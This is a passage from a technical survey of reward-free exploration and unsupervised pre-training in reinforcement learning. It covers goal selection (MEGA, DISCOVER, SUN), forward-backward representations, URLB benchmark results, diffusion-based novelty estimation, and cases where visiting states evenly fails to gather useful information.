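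The block-stacking task exposed a weakness. After about 5 million steps, MEGA's performance began to deteriorate because the table had no walls and the agent started to pursue hard-to-reach goals beyond its edge. A variant called OMEGA avoids this when the desired goals are known. It uses one of them with probability

1 / max(KL(desired‖achieved) − 3, 1),

and otherwise chooses as MEGA does. The probability is zero while the buffer misses some desired goals, and 1 once the divergence has fallen to 4. Pitis and colleagues also warn that an unconstrained agent of this kind may set itself unsafe goals.

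### What has replaced or extended them

When there is a single known target, later work directs exploration towards it. *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) scores each achieved goal by how reliably the agent can reach it, how uncertain the value estimates are, and how close the goal seems to the target. In point mazes, MEGA and the other undirected rules eventually succeeded in two dimensions but consistently failed above three, while DISCOVER solved mazes with up to six. Undirected rules have to cover the whole space, and a region 20 cells wide has 400 cells in two dimensions but 64 million in six, whereas the route to one target remains a narrow corridor.

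For methods without a target, the main development has been better handling of goals the agent can't reach. *SUN* scores a goal by V(s,g)/n(g), where n(g) counts past visits to g and V(s,g) is the expected value of γ^T, with T the number of steps needed to reach g from state s. With γ = 0.99, a goal ten steps away with 50 visits scores 0.018, and one 100 steps away with two visits scores 0.183. A goal the agent can't reach, such as one behind a locked door, scores zero however rarely it has been visited. The agent also drops its goal if V falls below its value when the goal was chosen, which suggests that the goal has become harder to reach or that the first estimate was wrong.

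The experiments used grid worlds with traps and isolated rooms as well as standard control tasks, with 20 runs each. Averaged over training, the entropy of goal visits was 0.89 of the maximum with SUN, 0.85 with AdaGoal, which picks goals on which several value networks disagree, 0.83 with a version of DISCOVER that had no target, and 0.71 with random actions. MEGA was not among the baselines. The baseline most similar to it, SUN without V, did well in MountainCar but failed where some goals were unreachable. But MEGA filters out goals with low estimated values, so this result does not show how MEGA would have performed.

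SUN's counts, like other counts, stop being useful with images. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that MEGA's density estimates take more computation as the buffer grows. Apart from the density estimator, the paper treats MEGA as a special case of its own method.

### From goals to any reward

A goal amounts to a reward of 1 in the desired state and 0 elsewhere. Many tasks need a richer reward, such as one for walking at a given speed while keeping the body level. The successor measure makes it possible to prepare for such tasks. M(s′|s,a) is the discounted number of future visits to s′ after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows some policy. Apart from a constant factor, it is the distribution of future states that Bolland and colleagues use. The value of an action under any reward r is then

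Q(s,a) = Σ M(s′|s,a) r(s′).

An agent can learn M without a reward, but M depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on the reward. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) deals with this by training a whole family of policies, each labelled by a vector z of d numbers. For every z, two neural networks approximate the successor measure:

M(s′|s,a) ≈ F(s,a,z)ᵀ B(s′) ρ(s′).

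The forward network F summarises what follows a state–action pair, and the backward network B summarises how to reach a state. ρ(s′) is the share of s′ in the training data. In state s, policy z takes the action a with the highest F(s,a,z)ᵀz.

Once someone names a reward, the algorithm computes a single average over stored states, z_r = E[r(s)B(s)], and runs the policy with that label. Substituting the approximation into the formula for Q gives

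Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z_r)ᵀ Σ B(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′) = F(s,a,z_r)ᵀ z_r.

The policy therefore takes the action with the highest value given how it will act afterwards, which is the condition for an optimal policy. If the approximation were exact, this would hold for every reward.

For example, suppose the data contain equal numbers of states from a left and a right room, with B = (1, 0) in the left room and (0, 1) in the right. A reward of 1 in the right room gives z_r = (0, 0.5). Let F be (16, 4) for going left and (4, 16) for going right. With γ = 0.9, going left gives 8 discounted visits to the left room and 2 to the right, and going right gives the reverse. The values Fᵀz_r are 2 for going left and 8 for going right, so the agent goes right.

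### Why the data limit the result

The average z_r covers only stored states. If the only reward lies behind a door the agent never opened, every term in the average is zero, so z_r carries no information about the task. Rare states cause a milder version of the same problem. If one stored state in 10,000 shows a robot running fast, an average over 100,000 states includes only about ten that are relevant to a reward for running.

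Better data cannot remove every error. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state–action pairs, which is infinitely many in a continuous environment. With fewer dimensions, the predicted optimal values are arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. Training may also not converge, because F determines the policies, which in turn determine what F must predict.

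Their remedy is to learn the successor measure only for the policy that gathered the data, then improve on that policy once for each reward. This raised zero-shot performance by an average of 24% across ten control domains. But with only one step of improvement, the result probably depends at least as much as before on how the data were gathered.

Most studies of forward-backward (FB) representations train them on existing datasets, such as ExORL's. When an agent must gather its own data, it can explore by running policies with random labels z. These labels also stand in for rewards during training, which is why *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the approach "pseudo reward-free".

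### FB-MEBE: entropy over behaviours on a walking robot

Random labels worked poorly for Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. They trained FB representations on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, without outside data. The replay buffer filled with similar, slow movements, and the learned policies dragged the robot's feet. Earlier work on humanoid robots had guided exploration with recordings of human movement, but no comparably large collection exists for four-legged robots.

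Their method, FB-MEBE, adapts MEGA's objective by maximising the entropy of the behaviours the robot has achieved. A behaviour is a label z, and the label for reaching state s is B(s). To choose what to practise, the algorithm samples stored states with weights

(q(s) + ε)^(−β), with β = 2 and ε = 0.1,

where q is a density estimate from a normalising flow, a neural network that gives explicit densities. It then runs the policies labelled B(s). These make up 80% of exploration, and random labels the rest. This is Skew-Fit's reweighting with a stronger exponent. In the three-room example, leaving ε aside, it would choose the cellar 89% of the time, so it comes closer to MEGA's focus on the rarest goal than to uniform goals.

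The second addition is a regulariser for the robot's gait. A separate value network Q_reg predicts future penalties for joint acceleration, abrupt changes of action and feet that slide on the ground. Each policy then maximises

F(s,a,z)ᵀz + 20 Q_reg(s,a).

Hu and colleagues compared FB-MEBE with three alternatives: plain FB with random labels, FB with random labels and the regulariser, and FB-MEBE with β = 0, which practises stored states without favouring rare ones. They tested all four on tracking a commanded velocity (17 tasks) and holding a commanded body orientation, with five runs per method. The paper's text also gives 17 orientation tasks, but its detailed results show 12.

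On the velocity tasks, FB-MEBE had the highest average return. Its advantage came at high speeds, and all the methods did reasonably well at moderate ones. Entropy and return both rose as β increased. On the orientation tasks, FB-MEBE matched the best alternative but learned more slowly than the version with β = 0. It did better at steep angles but worse at small ones, even compared with random labels plus the regulariser. Small tilts are close to the starting posture, so random exploration already covers them, while FB-MEBE explores elsewhere. Its behaviours had the highest entropy in both sets of tasks.

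The policies then ran on a real Go2 without further training. An operator set targets with a joystick, and the robot walked forward with its body pitched at 15° and turned while keeping its body at a height of 0.32 metres. Hu and colleagues describe the movements as stable and natural, but they give no tracking errors or success rates for the real robot. They believe this is the first time anyone has trained FB entirely on data from a robot's own exploration in simulation and then run it on real hardware.

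### What the regulariser says about pure coverage

For the velocity tasks, FB-MEBE estimates density only over the robot's forward and sideways velocity. Sliding and walking at one metre per second therefore count as the same behaviour, and the entropy objective does not favour walking. On real hardware, however, whether a policy is usable depends on how the robot achieves that velocity.

Including every joint in the density estimate would not solve this, because an even spread over all joint positions and speeds would include many awkward movements. The objective can even favour falls, because it rewards rare states and a falling robot briefly moves at unusual velocities. For the velocity tasks, Hu and colleagues therefore discard states in which the robot tilts by more than 21.5°. They keep these states for the orientation tasks, where the user may want a steep tilt.

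Adding the regulariser to plain FB reduced foot dragging but also lowered both entropy and returns. Hu and colleagues suspect that the robot learned to move less because standing still incurs the fewest penalties. Exploration towards rare velocities counteracted this. The comparison didn't include entropy-seeking exploration without the regulariser, so it doesn't show how bad the gaits would have been with coverage alone. But the successful system relied on human judgement to choose the variables, the states to discard and the movements to penalise.

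### When the reward itself must be found

Computing z_r requires stored states with known rewards. If the reward comes from a user's reactions or from changing electricity prices, the agent may have to act to observe it. One option is to run a general explorer again and relabel the data it collects. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) instead explores with the pre-trained model, choosing which of its policies to run at each step.

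Their model uses successor features, a close relative of FB. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = φ(s)ᵀz_r, and predicts the discounted total of each feature, ψ(s,z), under every policy z. The weights z_r are unknown. After each step the agent fits an estimate ẑ to the rewards seen so far and updates the matrix

V = λI + Σ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ,

which records how thoroughly it has sampled each direction in feature space. Here λ is a small constant and I the identity matrix. The agent then runs the policy with the highest value of

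ψ(s,z)ᵀẑ + √β · √(ψ(s,z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s,z)).

The first term is the return it expects, and the second is high for policies that lead to poorly sampled features.

If each feature marks one region of the environment, V contains visit counts plus λ. If its entries are 16 for one region and 4 for another, and β = 1, a policy expected to make eight discounted visits to the first region gets a bonus of 8/√16 = 2, and one expected to make eight to the second gets 8/√4 = 4. When the agent ignores rewards, this closely resembles the older count-based bonuses. Bagot and colleagues measure remaining uncertainty by the determinant of V⁻¹, which is also related to coverage. With one feature per region and a small λ, minimising this determinant over a fixed number of steps is the same as maximising the average log-probability of the regions, the quantity L from the theory of reward-free exploration.

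Once rewards arrive, an entropy maximiser keeps returning to every region, including those it has already found to be worthless. The uncertainty rule abandons a region when that region's expected return plus bonus falls below another's. It also ignores differences its features do not capture. In the tests, the agent entered each region but had no reason to visit the far corners, which an entropy maximiser would have sought out. Ignoring such differences saves effort if the features describe the task well, but if the reward depends on something they leave out, the agent cannot learn the right weights however long it explores.

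The evidence so far comes from a 9 × 9 grid with nine features. Over ten random tasks with noisy rewards, the agent could carry out the best policy after about 100 to 150 steps, while a complete offline dataset would need the rewards of all 81 states. The researchers set the exploration weight β by hand, holding it at 1 for the first 50 steps and lowering it to zero by step 150. They picked each policy from 10,000 random labels because gradient-based search was unstable. They compared the uncertainty rule only with a random agent and one that visited every state, so no experiment has yet tested it against an entropy-maximising policy on the same unknown reward.

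## Does a policy pre-trained this way learn new tasks faster?

Fine-tuning is less demanding than zero-shot learning because the agent can keep interacting with the environment after it is given the task. Pre-training only has to provide a better start than random weights. It often does, most clearly when rewards are rare. But pre-training methods that don't maximise state entropy have often done as well or better, and some pre-trained agents have learned more slowly than agents that started from random weights.

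### What the agent keeps

The agent usually keeps the weights of its policy, its value function and, if it learns from images, its encoder. The value function learned to predict the intrinsic reward, so its estimates are wrong for the new task, although its features may still be useful. The policy can lead the agent to a reward that random actions would miss.

Suppose an agent must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row. A wrong choice sends it back to the start, and only the last state gives a reward. An agent that acts randomly takes an average of about 2.1 million steps to reach the reward, so it has about a 5% chance of reaching it within 100,000 steps. The policy with the highest state entropy always chooses correctly, because that is the only way to visit all 21 states equally often, and it reaches the reward in 20 steps. If every correct choice gave a small reward,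 an agent without pre-training would soon learn to choose correctly too, and pre-training would help much less.

### Early results with MEPOL and APT

Mutti et al. used MEPOL's policies as the starting point for control tasks with rare rewards and found the tasks easier to learn than from random weights. Liu and Abbeel then tested pre-training from images. Their APT agent explored for 5 million steps without a reward before fine-tuning. The baselines included DrQ, the learning algorithm on which APT is built, without any pre-training, and a version of MEPOL that used APT's encoder. The first three rows of the table give total reward, and the last three, where rewards are rare, give success rates:

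| Task | DrQ, no pre-training | MEPOL | APT | Soft actor-critic from the true state, no pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 660 | 156 | 671 | 772 |
| Hopper, hop | 315 | 61 | 398 | 285 |
| Walker, run | 713 | 275 | 789 | 801 |
| Cheetah, jump | 0 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Hopper, reach | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Walker, turn over | 0 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

With frequent rewards, APT's advantage over DrQ was small compared with the variation across only three runs. With rare rewards, the advantage was very large. MEPOL helped on two of the rare-reward tasks but did much worse than DrQ on the other three.

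On Atari, APT's median score was 43.5% of human level after 250 million steps of exploration and 100,000 steps with each game's reward, compared with 28.4% for DrQ alone. Part of the difference arose because APT updated its networks twice per step and DrQ only once; with one update, APT scored 39.2%. MEPOL scored 0.3%. SPR, which trains its encoder to predict its own future features, reached 41.5% in the same 100,000 steps without pre-training. A better learning algorithm therefore helped almost as much as 250 million steps of exploration, although the two could be combined.

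### A common benchmark

These early studies used different learning algorithms, tasks and budgets, so their scores were hard to compare. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, introduced a common test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. It has three simulated bodies with four tasks each:

- Walker, a two-legged body that moves in a vertical plane, has to stand, walk, run and flip.
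- Quadruped, a four-legged body, has to stand, walk, run and jump.
- The Jaco robot arm has to reach four different positions.

An agent explores for up to 2 million steps without a task reward. The researchers then copy its weights, empty the replay buffer and train the agent on one task for 100,000 steps. They divide its score by that of an agent trained on the task from scratch for 2 million steps, and consider the benchmark solved when the result is close to 100%. All methods use DDPG when the input is simulator states and a related algorithm when it is images, and they differ in their intrinsic reward.

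Laskin and colleagues tested the same eight exploration methods as ExORL. They called the three groups knowledge-based, which use prediction error (ICM, RND and Disagreement), data-based, which use state entropy (APT and ProtoRL), and competence-based, which learn skills (DIAYN, SMM and APS).

No method solved the benchmark, and the best reached 40–70%. When agents observed simulator states, one with random initial weights was competitive with most pre-trained ones. Laskin and colleagues name APT and ProtoRL as the leading methods there, but the scores for individual tasks show a less clear advantage. On Quadruped, an agent without pre-training averaged 254 points. APT averaged 464, RND and Disagreement both averaged about 670, and ICM averaged 203, which was worse than no pre-training.

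With images, most methods lost 20–50% of their performance. Averaging the scores for individual tasks after 2 million steps of pre-training from images gives:

| Group | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 119 | 224 |
| Knowledge-based | 300 | 301 |
| Data-based | 165 | 177 |
| Competence-based | 91 | 221 |

The data-based average for Walker combines very different scores for ProtoRL (269) and APT (61). APT's poor result seems to contradict Liu and Abbeel's, but the benchmark's version trained its encoder to predict transitions and actions instead of using contrastive learning. The benchmark also includes none of the three rare-reward tasks on which APT had its largest advantage in their tests.

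Laskin and colleagues suspect that the skill methods did poorly because they learned too few skills. An episode on the benchmark continues after the body falls over, so the easiest skills to tell apart may be different ways of lying on the ground.

### Longer pre-training did not always help

Laskin and colleagues tested whether longer pre-training improves fine-tuning, for each group of methods and each body, with both states and images. In nine of the 18 comparisons, fine-tuning either did not improve with longer pre-training or got worse, although we would expect an agent that explores for longer to learn new tasks faster. They regard this as potentially the biggest drawback of the methods they tested.

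When agents learned from images, for example, RND's average score on Quadruped rose from 218 after 100,000 steps of pre-training to 381 after 2 million, while ProtoRL's fell from 228 to 191. One possible reason is that ProtoRL evens out the state visits in the replay buffer rather than those of the current policy, so the last policy may be a worse starting point than an earlier one. Laskin and colleagues suggest that better ways of fine-tuning might solve part of the problem.

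### SEMDICE and later skill methods

SEMDICE can test this explanation because it maximises the state entropy of the current policy, not of the buffer. Lee, Sun and Abbeel ran it on all 12 benchmark tasks with ten seeds each, using the standard budgets but smaller networks. After fine-tuning, it significantly outperformed all the data-based and knowledge-based baselines. They also noticed that the data-based baselines sometimes produced policies that left the agent nearly motionless, whereas SEMDICE's policies kept it moving.

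These results fit the idea that the policy's own state entropy matters for fine-tuning. But SEMDICE's whole learning procedure differs from those of the baselines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. SEMDICE also scored lower than CIC, a skill method that uses contrastive learning to link skills to states. Lee, Sun and Abbeel think adding similar representation learning to SEMDICE could improve it. CIC's success shows that skill methods in general aren't limited to the weak results of the original competence-based group.

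### A diffusion model that measures novelty

Ying, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, return to estimating density with a neural network, as SMM did, but use a diffusion model. Image generators use such models to turn random noise into pictures. Their method, ExDM, uses one to judge how common a state is in the replay buffer:

1. Take a stored state s and mix it with random noise ε, giving α_t s + σ_t ε. The numbers α_t and σ_t set the proportions, and t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost only noise).
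2. Train a network to predict ε from the noisy state.
3. Use the network's average squared error over many values of t and ε as the intrinsic reward for s.
4. Train a policy on this reward, run it and add the new states to the buffer.

The network separates common states from the noise more accurately than unusual ones, because it has seen many similar examples. With suitable weights for different noise levels, the average error is an upper bound on −log p(s), up to a constant, where p is the model's density. ExDM leaves out these weights, so its reward only approximates the usual −log d, with d taken over the buffer instead of the current policy. Like SMM's reward, it is also high on states that the network fits badly for reasons other than rarity.

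Generating actions with a diffusion model takes several passes through a network, so ExDM explores with a Gaussian policy, which chooses an action and adds noise drawn from a bell curve. A second diffusion model learns which actions the buffer contains in each state and can serve as another starting policy for later tasks.

The researchers first measured exploration in seven two-dimensional mazes. Each agent took 100,000 steps, and its coverage was the share of small squares it visited at least once. In the simplest maze, ExDM covered 99% and MEPOL 98%. In the largest, ExDM covered 71%, MEPOL 59%, CIC 47%, RE3 46% and RND 33%, averaged over ten seeds. Ying and colleagues report up to 51% higher coverage, which matches ExDM's advantage over CIC in the largest maze, but its advantage over MEPOL there is 20%. ExDM also needs more computation per step. It completed only about 16,600 steps in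 the time RND took for 100,000, but by then it had covered 40% of the maze, compared with RND's 33%.

They then used the benchmark's budgets and simulator states, and added a one-legged hopper with four tasks of its own. The table shows the average score over each body's four tasks after fine-tuning the Gaussian policy. The maximum is 250 for the Jaco arm and 1,000 for the other bodies:

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Jaco arm | Hopper |
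|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExDM | 685 | 778 | 179 | 190 |
| APT | 758 | 471 | 109 | 183 |
| MEPOL | 622 | 499 | 127 | 112 |
| RE3 | 612 | 651 | 105 | 143 |
| RND | 606 | 599 | 105 | 167 |
| CIC | 728 | 621 | 146 | 133 |
| CeSD (a skill method) | 655 | 761 | 145 | 126 |

ExDM had the highest score on nine of the 16 tasks. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs, was 80% of the score of an agent trained on the task for 2 million steps. CeSD reached 71%, CIC 68%, RND 59%, MEPOL 48% and RE3 46%. APT, which beat ExDM on all four Walker tasks, is missing from this overall ranking.

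ExDM also improved with longer pre-training, so the decline in the original benchmark is not inevitable. But MEPOL and RE3, which also maximise state entropy, scored lower overall than RND. APT beat RND on three of the four bodies but did worse on the fourth, Quadruped. The way an algorithm estimates novelty and learns from the estimate seems to matter at least as much as whether its stated goal is to maximise state entropy.

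### Does even coverage need a complex policy?

Ying and colleagues justify their use of diffusion models partly by arguing that simple policies cannot maximise state entropy. Their theorem concerns an environment with S states and A actions, which has M = A^S deterministic policies. The state distributions of these policies are the corners of the set of all achievable distributions. If the uniform distribution lies inside this set, some policy that randomises can visit all states equally often. The theorem states that the best policy is random and perfectly even with probability at least

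1 − M^S v^M,

where v is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on S. As the number of actions grows, M grows very quickly and this probability approaches 1.

The proof assumes that the state distributions of the deterministic policies are independent random points, spread uniformly over all possible distributions. This doesn't hold in real environments, where two policies that differ only in one rarely visited state have almost the same state distribution, and a robot's physics rules out most distributions. In the example with 20 correct choices, a deterministic policy already visits all states equally often.

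The theorem shows only that the best policy is usually random, not that it is complicated. In the earlier example with end states A, B and C, two coin tosses were enough. For continuous actions, Ying and colleagues give an example in which the agent picks a number from 0 to 1 once, and that number becomes its state. The best policy spreads its choices evenly over this interval, which a single bell curve cannot do exactly.

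A more practical argument concerns fine-tuning. In an earlier version of the work, Ying, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Diffusion Policy for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a buffer may contain several quite different behaviours. A Gaussian policy can centre on only one action in each state, so it may have to relearn a behaviour that it tried long ago. A diffusion policy can represent all of them and only needs to make the useful one more likely. (That version's intrinsic reward measured how unusual an action was in its state, which is not state entropy. The later version added the model of states.)

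The experiments do not yet support this argument. The diffusion policy beat other methods for fine-tuning diffusion policies, but it scored lower than ExDM's own Gaussian policy. That simpler policy, trained with a better novelty reward, gave the best results. Ying and colleagues suggest that 100,000 steps may be too few for the diffusion policy.

### Can fine-tuning erase the exploration?

Liu and Abbeel warn that fine-tuning is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network has learned. If rewards are rare, this can happen before the agent finds one. The intrinsic reward stops when fine-tuning begins, so the agent receives only zeros until it reaches the task's reward. Its value estimates drift towards zero, and the exploratory actions no longer have higher estimates than the others.

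Even modest forgetting can make an agent much less likely to find the reward. In the example with 20 correct choices, an agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of attempts. If that falls to 70%, it succeeds in fewer than one in a thousand. Once the agent has found the reward, forgetting how to explore does little harm, unless there is a better reward elsewhere.

As a remedy, Liu and Abbeel suggest adding new networks during fine-tuning. They point to an exploration strategy from Campos and colleagues for this phase, which mixes many short moves with occasional long ones. The agent can also keep receiving a state-entropy bonus alongside the task reward, as in the robustness experiments of Ashlag and colleagues. If a program can compute the task's reward from stored transitions, keeping the replay buffer would preserve the rare states the explorer found.

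ExDM's diffusion policy uses another remedy, a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained policy π_d. Its objective is the expected return minus β times the KL divergence between the new policy and π_d, added up over future steps with discounting. The algorithm alternates between estimating the value Q(s,a) of each action under this objective and updating the policy to

π(a|s) ∝ π_d(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β).

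With β = 1/3, the value used in the experiments, if one action is worth one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises to about 20 times the pre-trained ratio. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Ying and colleagues prove that, with exact updates, no round of this procedure lowers the objective. But the method scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning of the Gaussian policy, so the results do not yet show that protecting the pre-trained behaviour improves performance.

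### Is it the policy or the encoder that helps?

An agent that explores from images also trains its encoder, which might account for most of the benefit. The 2022 survey *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes exploration and representation learning as inseparable in this setting. Laskin and colleagues found that agents starting from random weights were competitive when given simulator states but did poorly when given images, which suggests that learning to interpret images was an important part of the gain.

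Liu and Abbeel's experiments support the same conclusion. On Atari, replacing APT's trained encoder with a fixed random one removed most of APT's advantage over DrQ. In their control tasks with rare rewards, soft actor-critic succeeded in 56–71% of attempts without pre-training when it received the simulator's true state, while DrQ, which had to learn from images, almost always failed. The algorithms differ in other ways too, but soft actor-critic's success shows that the rewards could be found without pre-training.

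Tests that use simulator states help separate the two effects because the agent has no image encoder to train. SEMDICE and ExDM both improved on older methods in such tests, so an image encoder cannot explain their gains. But the hidden layers of the policy and value networks can still learn useful features. A clearer test would copy only the policy or only the encoder to the new task and compare the results.

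Pre-training can also produce a model of how the environment behaves. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports that a model-based agent learning from images reached near-optimal scores, far above the first baselines. The paper also notes that the learned model is especially useful in this benchmark because the environment is almost identical during pre-training and fine-tuning. A robot would not have this advantage if it moved to another building or one of its joints wore out.

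### Pre-training across several environments

Mutti, Mancassola and Restelli (2021), in *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning in Multiple Environments*, train one exploring policy on a group of environments that have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The agent explores one randomly drawn environment at a time, and may later have to learn a task in any of them.

Maximising the average entropy across environments can produce a policy that explores the common ones well but a rare, difficult one badly. The researchers therefore maximise the average entropy of the worst episodes, known in finance as conditional value at risk. Suppose eight out of ten episodes have an entropy of 3 and two have an entropy of 1. The overall average is 2.6, but the worst fifth averages only 1. A policy that reaches 2.6 in every episode has the same overall average, and its worst fifth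 also averages 2.6.

The αMEPOL algorithm runs a batch of episodes in randomly drawn environments and uses nearest neighbours to estimate each episode's entropy separately. It then keeps only the fraction α with the lowest entropy and adjusts the policy to raise the entropy of such episodes. The MEPOL baseline uses all episodes, which corresponds to α = 1.

In one experiment, the agent explored four connected rooms with a sloping floor. The slope made exploration easier in 80% of episodes and kept the agent away from two of the rooms in the other 20%. MEPOL came close to the best possible entropy on the easy slope but did badly on the hard one. With α = 0.2, αMEPOL had about the same average entropy as MEPOL but explored similarly well on both slopes.

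The researchers then fine-tuned both policies on 50 randomly placed goals, with a reward only near the goal. αMEPOL's policy learned well on both slopes, while MEPOL's learned well on the easy slope but did not do significantly better on the hard one than a policy with random initial weights. When a simulated ant had to climb to a given step of a staircase, agents starting from MEPOL or from random weights barely learned, while those starting from αMEPOL made progress but remained below the maximum reward. In a grid world where the hard version had a door and reversed the agent's movements, αMEPOL learned slightly worse than MEPOL in the easy version but much better in the hard one.

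Mutti and colleagues also compared αMEPOL with MAML, which trains a network on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. αMEPOL's policy led to higher returns even when MAML had access to the task rewards during pre-training, although MAML did well when it had little time to adapt.

These results show that a single policy can prepare an agent for several known environments. The researchers fine-tuned the agents in environments from the same group they had explored, so the results don't establish that the policy will work in a new one. A user also has to choose α, which in the experiments equaled the probability of drawing the hardest environment. The user may not know that probability.

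Ying and colleagues tested ExDM on versions of Walker and Quadruped in which the agent must control several different bodies. After fine-tuning, ExDM's interquartile mean was 80%, compared with 70% for PEAC, a method designed for this problem, and 57% for RND. The comparison did not include APT, RE3 or MEPOL.

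## When does visiting states evenly fail to gather what a learner needs?

Some of the weak results so far may come from algorithms that maximise state entropy poorly. But even an agent that reaches the highest possible entropy can fail to gather information a later task needs, as a three-state example shows.

### A coin toss in place of an answer

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an agent that starts in a known state and chooses between two actions. TEST leads to state 0 in one possible world and to state 1 in the other, so it reveals which world the agent is in. RANDOM leads to each state with probability 1/2 in both worlds. The agent can never leave state 0 or state 1, so only its first choice matters.

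If the agent chooses TEST with probability p, its discounted state distribution has three entries: 1 − γ for the start, γ(1 + p)/2 for the state TEST leads to, and γ(1 − p)/2 for the other one. The entropy is

H = h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2),

where h is the entropy of a two-way choice, as in the earlier example with end states A, B and C. It is highest when p = 0. With γ = 0.9, always choosing RANDOM gives 1.37 bits and always choosing TEST gives 0.47 bits.

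Every entropy maximiser therefore chooses RANDOM in every run, for any discount factor between 0 and 1. It then sees a state that was equally likely in both worlds, and it learns nothing more by staying there. It can only guess where TEST would have led, and it will be wrong half the time. An agent that chose TEST knows the answer, and it can also imitate the results of RANDOM by tossing a coin.

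Viteri and colleagues turn this comparison into a general definition. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if a program given only A's record can imitate the record B would have produced. The imitation must work in every possible world and reach any required accuracy once A has run long enough. By this standard, TEST is strictly better than RANDOM.

State entropy ranks them in the opposite order because it counts all variety equally, including variety that comes from a coin in the environment. Including actions in the objective helps only a little. An agent that maximises entropy over state–action pairs chooses TEST in about 17% of runs with γ = 0.9, but only about 3% with γ = 0.99, because the first choice then makes up a smaller share of the run.

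The example concerns a finished policy in a single run. Viteri and colleagues make no claim about how well a learning algorithm explores during training, because the training history may already contain the missing evidence. An agent that can restart has to try both actions to discover that RANDOM gives higher entropy. If it initially chooses at random, the chance of ten episodes without a TEST is one in 1,024, and one TEST supplies that evidence. A researcher who keeps the replay buffer would then lose nothing. The policy fails when it has to explore somewhere new, for instance if a robot trained in many simulated buildings gets one attempt in a real one.

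### When a reward for information works

An agent can instead receive a reward for learning which world it is in. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible world, and updates this distribution after every observation. The information gain is the expected fall in the distribution's entropy. If both worlds in the three-state example are equally likely at first, TEST gains 1 bit and RANDOM gains nothing.

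Viteri and colleagues prove that a strictly better explorer always scores higher on undiscounted total information gain if the number of possible worlds is finite and the prior gives each a positive probability. The proof holds even if no policy can identify the world with certainty.

With infinitely many worlds, the guarantee can fail. One example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent either inspects the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or switches on a display of random digits and colours. It can hear the alarm in both cases. Under the prior used in this example, the total information gain is 2 bits whether or not the agent inspects. An agent that only listens becomes more and more certain, although no finite period of silence proves that the alarm will never ring. With any discount factor below 1, inspection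 is better because earlier information counts for more.

How we measure a change in beliefs also matters. Suppose one action reveals four unknown bits at once, and another reveals three of them one by one and never the fourth. The information gain is 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the first action scores 1.875 and the second scores 3, so the agent chooses the second action even though it reveals less.

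Computing information gain also requires a list of possible worlds and a prior over them, which nobody has for a robot in an ordinary building. Curiosity methods don't require this list, but they can lead an agent to seek out noise. On the alarm machine, the two prediction-based rewards that Viteri and colleagues analyse make the agent skip the inspection and watch the random display.

### Some states need more samples than others

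Randomness causes a different problem when the agent has to estimate what its actions do. Suppose a robot can push a door in each of two states. In state A the door opens half the time, and in state B 99% of the time. If the door opens with probability q, an estimate of q from N tries has variance q(1 − q)/N, so the same number of tries leaves much more uncertainty about A.

With 600 tries at each door, the two variances add up to 0.00043. With 1,000 tries at door A and 200 at door B, they add up to 0.00030. Reaching that lower sum with even visits would take about 1,740 tries in total, instead of 1,200.

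Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Driven Exploration*, give the general rule. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of one sample from source i, and let wᵢ measure how strongly the final decision depends on the estimate for that source. If a share pᵢ of N samples comes from source i, the variance of the value that determines the decision is approximately

(1/N) Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²/pᵢ.

This is smallest when pᵢ is proportional to |wᵢ|σᵢ. If both doors matter equally, A should get about five times as many tries as B. If the decision depends ten times as strongly on B, then B should get about twice as many as A. With two equally important states, visiting evenly never takes more than twice as many samples as the best split, but with n states it can take up to n times as many.

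Their method, VarDE, estimates σᵢ and wᵢ as it goes along. It takes the next sample where

wᵢ²σᵢ²/(Nᵢ(Nᵢ + 1))

is largest, with Nᵢ the number of samples so far. This is approximately how much one more sample would reduce the variance of the decision value.

Luong and colleagues illustrate the rule with three options. Option 1 gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.60. Options 2 and 3 always give close to 0.59 and 0.56. After 40 tries of each, the observed average for option 1 happens to be 0.42. A common exploration bonus of 1/√40 raises this to 0.58, which is still below option 2, so the agent may abandon the best option. Sampling the options evenly would avoid this, but would use two thirds of the tries on options 2 and 3, whose averages are clear after a few tries. Option 1 needs about 8,500 tries before its standard error falls to 0.01, its true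 lead over option 2. VarDE keeps returning to option 1 because its average is the most uncertain.

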